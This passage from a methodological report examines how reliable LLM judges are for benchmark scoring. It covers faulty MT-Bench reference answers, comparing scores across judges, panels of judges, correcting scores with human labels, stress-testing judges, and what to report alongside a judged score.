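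$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\,0(1-3)+(-1)(3-0)+3(0-1)\,\big| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|0-3-3| = 3.$$

GPT-4's reference answer uses the same formula but drops a minus sign, which turns the last step into 0 + 3 − 3. It therefore gives an area of 0 and concludes that the three points lie on a line. A judge that follows this reference will mark a correct answer wrong, and judges in Krumdick and colleagues' tests mostly followed faulty references.

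Fifteen bad reference answers can noticeably change an MT-Bench score. If a model answers all 15 questions correctly and the judge gives it 4 instead of 10 each time, its average over 160 ratings falls by 15 × 6 / 160, or 0.56 points. That is probably close to the worst case, but much smaller losses could still matter. In *RLBFF*, the best model beat o3-mini by 0.24 points (9.50 to 9.26), or about 38 points in total across the 160 ratings.

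These mistakes also hurt strong models more than weak ones. A strong model that answers the triangle question correctly loses a rating it earned, while a weak model that gets it wrong deserved a low rating anyway. Keeping the original references may therefore understate how much recent models have improved on those of 2023.

Whether to correct a known mistake in a benchmark's reference answers depends on the comparison. When adding one model to an existing leaderboard with the original judge, there is a good case for keeping the mistakes, because correcting them would mean judging the new model against different references from the older ones. If the aim is to find out which of several models is better, it makes more sense to correct the references and judge all the models again. If the original judge is no longer available, new scores already aren't comparable with the old ones, so there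 is little reason to keep the mistakes.

A corrected benchmark also needs its own name or version number, because "MT-Bench with corrected references" could mean at least two different tests. Krumdick and colleagues' set, (C)MT-Bench, covers maths and reasoning. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also used checked references for coding questions.

With a new judge, a benchmark's original judging prompt is a reasonable choice, but not obviously better than one written for that judge. Lushtaku and colleagues tested this on recent votes from the Arena. Gemini 3.1 Flash had a kappa of 0.16 with the voters using Arena-Hard's prompt and 0.17 using their own prompt. For GPT-5.4-nano, AlpacaEval's prompt and theirs both gave 0.11. Changing the prompt made no clear difference to agreement, but Arena-Hard's prompt cost $1.14 per thousand judgments and theirs cost $0.47, presumably because Arena-Hard's has the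 judge write its own answer first.

### A 2024 score beside a 2026 score

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of human ratings for training models and lists an MT-Bench score of 8.16 for Llama 3 70B Instruct. The researchers used GPT-4-0125-preview as the judge because they considered it stronger than GPT-4-0613, which their group had used in earlier work.

Suppose a developer tests a new model in December 2026 on the same questions with the same judging prompt. GPT-4-0125-preview is no longer available, so the developer uses a current judge, and the new model scores 8.60. That is 0.44 points higher than Llama 3's score, but the new model may not be better, because several parts of the two tests differ or may differ.

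| Part of the test | Do the two scores match? |
|---|---|
| Questions | Yes |
| Judging prompt | Yes |
| Aggregation | Yes, both are averages of 160 ratings |
| Judge | No |
| Judge's reasoning | Probably not, since many current models reason before replying |
| Reference answers | Only if both tests used the same version |
| Candidate's settings, such as temperature and maximum length | Uncertain unless both studies published them |
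| Candidate's chance to have seen the questions | No, because they have been public since 2023 and the new model may have trained on them |

The apparent gain combines the difference between the models with the effect of changing the protocol. If S_old and S_new are the scores under the old and new protocols, then

$$S_{\text{new}}(\text{new model})-S_{\text{old}}(\text{Llama}) = \underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(\text{new model})-S_{\text{new}}(\text{Llama})}_{\text{difference between the models}}+\underbrace{S_{\text{new}}(\text{Llama})-S_{\text{old}}(\text{Llama})}_{\text{change of protocol}}.$$

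The developer has the two scores on the left but not S_new(Llama), the score that Llama 3's old answers would get from the new judge. The next table shows two invented possibilities. In Ayyagari's experiment, judges' average MT-Bench scores for the same answers differed by almost two points, so shifts of this size are plausible.

| | If the new judge is more generous | If the new judge is stricter |
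|---|---|---|
| New model, new judge | 8.60 | 8.60 |
| Llama 3, 2024 judge | 8.16 | 8.16 |
| Llama 3's old answers, new judge | 8.90 | 7.60 |
| Apparent gain | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Gain with the same judge | −0.30 | +1.00 |

The new model could be slightly worse than Llama 3 or much better, and the two original scores can't show which. To find out, the developer needs to judge Llama 3's answers again:

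1. Find Llama 3's stored answers to both turns of all 80 questions. If nobody kept them, the developer can generate new ones, because Meta released the model's weights. That may be impossible for a closed model that its provider has retired.
2. Have the new judge grade both models' answers with the same prompt, reference answers and settings.
3. Subtract one model's rating from the other's on each question, then average the differences. Their spread shows how uncertain the average is.

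For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their average over 80 questions has a standard error of 1.5/√80, or about 0.17. The new model's deficit of 0.30 in the first case could then easily be due to chance, but its lead of 1.00 in the second could not.

When the judge changes, every model in the comparison needs rejudging. Rejudging one old model and adjusting the others by the change in its score works only if the new judge raises or lowers every score by the same amount. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-5 as the judge on OmniAssistBench, Gemini 3 Pro gained 2.6 points and Qwen3-Omni lost 1.6. Adjusting Qwen3-Omni's score by Gemini's change would have made it 4.2 points too high.

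Rejudging usually costs very little. Judging 28 models on Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts, in both answer orders, takes 42,000 judgments. That would cost about $48 at the price Lushtaku and colleagues paid to run Arena-Hard's prompt with Gemini 3.1 Flash. Longer answers or a more expensive judge would increase the cost, but generating the answers again would often cost more than judging them.

Rejudging can't remove every difference. If the older study cut off long answers, those answers will still be incomplete. If the new model trained on the benchmark's questions, it will keep that advantage with any judge. The new judge may also favour a model from its own family, so a fair comparison still depends on the choice of judge.

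### Comparisons within one study

A study that runs all its models through one protocol can compare their scores with each other, even if that protocol differs from the published benchmark's. In *RLBFF*, Qwen3-32B scored 44.0 on Arena-Hard v2.0 before further training, 47.5 after training with a conventional reward model and 55.6 after training with the new method. All three scores come from the same judge, baseline and scoring rule, so the 11.6-point gain is good evidence that the new method improved the answers by that judge's standards.

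Many papers put their own scores and published ones in a single table, which makes the scores look more comparable than they are. In *HelpSteer2*, the best trained model scored 8.28 on MT-Bench, just above Llama 3 70B Instruct at 8.16. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured the first score and took the second from an external leaderboard. The table lists the same judge for both, but the reference answers and generation settings may have differed. The gap of 0.12 points, or 19 rating points over 160 ratings, is also below Ayyagari's threshold of 0.2 for a reliable difference.

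A result can be wrong even if every model is judged with the same protocol. Mahadik and colleagues point out that their two judges could agree because they share biases, or because of the common prompts, baselines and scoring rules. Keeping the original prompts made their experiment easier to interpret, but prevented them from finding out whether another prompt would have favoured different settings.

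## What makes a judged score more trustworthy?

Researchers have proposed four main remedies for unreliable judges: combining several judges, correcting their scores with human labels, stress-testing them, and reporting their performance in more detail. Each remedy deals with different errors. Combining judges, for example, can correct a mistake that one judge makes, but not one that most of them share.

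### Panels of judges

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues replaced a single judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models. According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's summary, the panel correlated better with human judgments, showed less self-preference and cost much less.

A panel of judges from different model families dilutes self-preference. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own family about 6.7 extra points on average. If one judge in a panel of three does this and the other two don't, the panel's average rises by about 2.2 points.

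Majority voting can also improve accuracy, but only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges are each right on 70% of items and their errors are independent, the majority will be right on about 84%:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}=0.837.$$

In practice, judges tend to find the same items difficult. Yang, Hou and Yang allow for this with a beta-binomial model, in which each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution:

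$$q\sim\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \alpha=ps,\quad \beta=(1-p)s,\quad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

Here p is the judges' average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is near 0, every item is about equally difficult. When ρ is near 1, the judges are either all right or all wrong. The chance that exactly k of K judges are right is

$$P(k)=\binom{K}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

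where B is the beta function. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, s is 0.43, α is 0.30 and β is 0.13. The table compares five such judges with five independent ones.

| Judges who are right | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 17.7% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 56.4% |
| Majority right | 84% | 71% |

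The correlated judges are unanimous on about 74% of items, which leaves few disagreements for a vote to settle. Adding more judges would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would reach only about 71% by the same formula.

Yang, Hou and Yang found correlations at least this high when they ran one model several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on LLMBar, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8.

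Repeated runs of one model share its blind spots, so we can infer little from these correlations about panels of different models, like Verga and colleagues'. Yang, Hou and Yang also tested mixed panels, and report that these too did worse than they would have if the judges' errors were independent. They give no correlation for the mixed panels, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit of using a panel was lost.

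Mixed panels helped more in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test, where judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. Averaging the ratings of three different models brought them 35% to 37% closer to the human average. Some models tended to rate too high and others too low, so their biases partly cancelled. If three judges' biases were unrelated and centred on zero, averaging would shrink the typical bias by 1 − 1/√3, or 42%, so this panel did nearly as well as could be expected. But the typical bias before averaging was only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. A panel also can't cancel a bias its members share, such as the preference for markdown that most of Soumik's judges showed.

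A panel of judges may do no better than its best member. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) had four judges check 32 transcripts of AI agents for rule violations. The best panel of three got 29 right, and so did each of the two best judges alone.

Yang, Hou and Yang also had pairs of judges debate LLMBar items for up to three rounds. When Qwen3 4B debated the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points between the first round and the last, to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on its own, so a developer would have done as well by using only the better judge. The software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, which may explain some of the rise, but it didn't save the raw text needed to check this.

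*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from added complexity. It compared a single clear rubric with four more elaborate methods, including judging each criterion separately and optimising the prompt automatically. On essays, biology tasks and harmful-content tests, the single rubric improved on the baseline judges most consistently, cutting error by 9 to 25 percentage points. Hashemi and colleagues did predict user satisfaction better by asking narrow questions, but they used several hundred human ratings to learn how to combine the answers.

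### Correcting scores with human labels

If people label a small sample of answers, researchers can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and adjust its score. Suppose people mark 200 answers as good or bad, and the judge grades the same answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 140 good answers | 126 | 14 |
| 60 bad answers | 12 | 48 |

The judge's rate of correct acceptance is 126/140, or 0.9, and its rate of correct rejection is 48/60, or 0.8. It then grades 1,000 more answers by itself and accepts 70% of them. If π is the true share of good answers, the judge should accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones:

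$$0.70=0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{0.70-0.20}{0.9-0.2}\approx 0.71.$$

The correction is small here because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel. If the judge accepted only 40% of another model's answers, the corrected figure would be 29%.

The corrected score also needs a wider interval than the judge's raw score. Only 60 bad answers went into the rate of correct rejection, so the true rate could easily be 0.7 or 0.9. Writing a for the rate of correct acceptance, r for the rate of correct rejection and o for the observed pass rate, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

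$$\frac{1}{(a+r-1)^2}\left[\frac{o(1-o)}{N}+\pi^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{n_{\text{good}}}+(1-\pi)^2\,\frac{r(1-r)}{n_{\text{bad}}}\right].$$

N is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and the other two counts come from the human sample. For the example, this gives the following results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 70% | ±2.8 points, ignoring the judge's mistakes |
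| Corrected, treating the judge's rates as exact | 71% | ±4.1 |
| Corrected, allowing for uncertainty in the rates | 71% | ±7.7 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 |

Having the judge grade 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin of error only from ±7.7 to ±6.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human sample. The developer would get a more precise estimate by using the human sample alone. With a better judge, for which both rates were 0.95, the margin of error on the corrected score would be about ±4.6 points, and using the judge would give the more precise estimate.

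In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive when a judge helps in this way. Their method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, while keeping the risk of wrongly approving a model at, say, 5%. If the limit is 25%, a judge with the rates above would reject 27.5% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. To pass, a model needs a rejection rate below a lower cut-off, which is 25.2% after allowing for chance in the 1,000 verdicts and 23.1% after also allowing for uncertainty in the judge's rates. The judge in the example rejected 30%, so the model would not pass.

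In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the method's results matched the theory. But all the practical methods tested did much worse than an ideal version that used the judge's exact rates. The formula can also understate uncertainty when samples are very small. If the judge happens to catch all ten bad answers in a sample, for example, the formula treats the judge's rate of correct rejection as exactly 100%.

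Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the average gap between people and the judge on the labelled sample, then adds it to the judge's score on the large sample. In the example, people accepted 70% of the 200 labelled answers and the judge accepted 69%, so the method adds one point to the judge's 70% on the large sample, giving 71%. The margin of error is about ±5.7 points, smaller than with the human labels alone. Feng, Shen and colleagues accept that this method is often more precise than theirs, but prefer to estimate the judge's two rates because those rates show what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

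Correcting scores for a judge's error rates can make them worse if a developer measures those rates on one model and applies them to another. Suppose models A and B both give good answers 60% of the time. The judge correctly accepts 90% of A's good answers and rejects 80% of its bad ones, but it rejects only 60% of B's bad answers because B's mistakes are harder to spot.

| | True share of good answers | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with A's rates |
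|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Model B | 60% | 70% | 71% |

The correction turns a false gap of 8 points into one of 11. Self-preference could have the same effect, since a judge that favours its own model family will probably accept more of that family's bad answers. The safe solution is to measure the rates separately for each candidate, but that requires a new human-labelled sample for each one, which removes much of the saving.

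The correction is also nearly useless for a judge that agrees only weakly with people. The same method works for win rates if "good" means that people preferred the candidate. On recent Arena votes, the best judges in Lushtaku and colleagues' test had a kappa of about 0.17. If the two verdicts are equally common, a + r − 1 is also about 0.17, so the correction multiplies sampling error by about six. Even if a and r were known exactly, a corrected win rate based on 1,000 verdicts would have a margin of error of around ±18 points.

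### Stress tests

A stress test can't repair a score, but it can expose a judge's weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues work at RAND, an American research institute, which released their Judge Reliability Harness as free software in February 2026. It starts with answers whose correct grades are known and has a language model alter them in several ways:

- It changes only the layout, by adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation.
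- It paraphrases the answer without changing its meaning.
- It makes the answer longer or shorter while keeping the same facts.
- It rewrites the answer so that it deserves the opposite verdict.
- It writes new answers to fit each grade on a scale.
- It edits an agent's transcript so that the agent breaks or follows the rules.

The software also submits unchanged copies to test repeatability. A second model checks the alterations, and a person can accept, edit or reject them.

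The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on PERSUADE, a collection of school essays graded from 1 to 6. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected grade.

| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
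| Layout, three versions | 73% to 83% | 50% to 62% | 35% to 53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Shorter | 73% | – | 48% |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev, Sloan and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes do. Only the HarmBench results clearly support this. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted judges more, and on PERSUADE, judges matched the expected grade about as often after layout changes as on unchanged copies. Their low match rate on the PERSUADE essays probably comes mostly from disagreement about what grade an essay deserves. A clearer test would count how often a judge's verdict changes between the original and altered answers, then subtract how often it changes when the judge is rerun on the same answer.

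Most worryingly, judges were right about only half of the FORTRESS answers that had been rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that judges often miss small edits that change whether a scientific claim is justified. But the samples had only about ten original items per benchmark, so differences of 10 or 20 points could easily be due to chance.

For the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet, whose written reasoning often contradicted its score. Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations they had inserted into transcripts, and Gemini wrongly flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that followed the rules. People had to edit 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations because the automatic alterations weren't good enough.

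No judge did best on everything. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on both safety benchmarks and tied for first on AgentHarm, at about a twentieth of Claude's cost per point of accuracy. None of the four benchmarks tests ordinary chat, so developers would need to run the software on answers from their own benchmark before choosing a judge.

### How often do researchers check a judge against people?

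*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 8% of all text-generation papers, including those that didn't use a judge, validate a judge against human judgment. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite this figure but describe it as a share of only the studies that used a judge.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues used language models to extract information from 14,171 papers presented at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then analysed the 3,334 papers on the most common text-generation tasks.

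| | Papers | Share of all | Share of those using a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text-generation papers | 3,334 | 100% | – |
| Used an LLM judge | 679 | 20.4% | 100% |
| Used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 13.0% | 63.8% |
| Compared the judge with people | 254 | 7.6% | 37.4% |

The correct figure for papers using a judge is therefore 37%. Validation stayed about as common as judges spread. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% compared a judge with people, which is about 35% of the papers that used one.

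These figures are approximate. People who checked 90 papers agreed with the automatic method 89% of the time on whether a paper had compared its judge with people. Some researchers may also have relied on an earlier validation of the same judge, which these figures would not include. But many could easily have made the comparison themselves. Of the 179 papers that used both a model judge and human evaluation without comparing them, 76% had the judge and the people assess at least one criterion in common.

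Agreement with people on overall quality doesn't validate a judge for narrower criteria. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues coded 70 papers by hand and found that judges typically had a moderately high correlation with people on overall quality, but the median correlation was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. They recommend testing the judge on each criterion a study uses, against either existing human ratings or a small new set.

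### What to report with a judged score

Four proposals from 2026 address different parts of the problem. Norman and colleagues want developers to validate a judge before using it, on at least one benchmark of human preferences and one of correct answers. They also warn against trusting a highly repeatable judge without checking its position bias. Ayyagari focuses on how precise a leaderboard is. Yorke asks researchers to choose a few reasonable alternative set-ups in advance, run each more than once, and report changes in individual verdicts as well as in the score. Yang, Hou and Yang ask for enough records to let someone else trace how a judge's text was converted into a number.

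The proposals overlap, and they reduce to nine items:

| What to report | Why | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version, judging prompt, temperature and reasoning budget | Each can change the score, and nobody can repeat the test without them | Ayyagari |
| Agreement with people, both raw and as kappa, on the same items | A precise and repeatable score can still be wrong | Norman and colleagues, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues |
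| Numbers of ties and unreadable replies, and how they counted | A default verdict can favour one answer | Yang, Hou and Yang |
| Effects of swapping the answers and padding them | Reruns don't reveal a consistent bias | Norman and colleagues, Yang, Hou and Yang |
| Disagreement between unchanged reruns, with stored replies switched off | It shows how much change to expect by chance | Norman and colleagues, Ayyagari, Yorke |
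| Results with a judge from another family and with alternative prompts chosen in advance | The conclusion may depend on one set-up, and choosing in advance prevents researchers from keeping only the most favourable | Ayyagari, Yorke |
| An interval for the difference between two models on the same prompts | Comparing two separate intervals makes too many models look tied | Ayyagari, Yang, Hou and Yang |
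| For panels, the correlation between errors as well as the number of judges | Five judges may be little better than one | Yang, Hou and Yang |
| All verdicts and the judge's raw replies | Others can check the parsing and recalculate the intervals | Ayyagari, Yang, Hou and Yang |

The main disagreement is over the number of reruns. Norman and colleagues ask for at least three, while Ayyagari asks for at least five for any published leaderboard entry. Even five runs give only a rough estimate for a single item. A candidate that loses all five could still have a true chance of winning as high as about 45%.

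Rerunning the judge is most useful to researchers who rely on individual verdicts. For a benchmark score, adding prompts improves precision much more. If Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every answer to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts five times instead of once, the standard error of a score near 50% would fall only from about 2.2 points to 2.1. Judging answers to 2,500 different prompts once each would take the same number of judgments and reduce the error to about 1.0, although the candidate models would have to write the extra answers.
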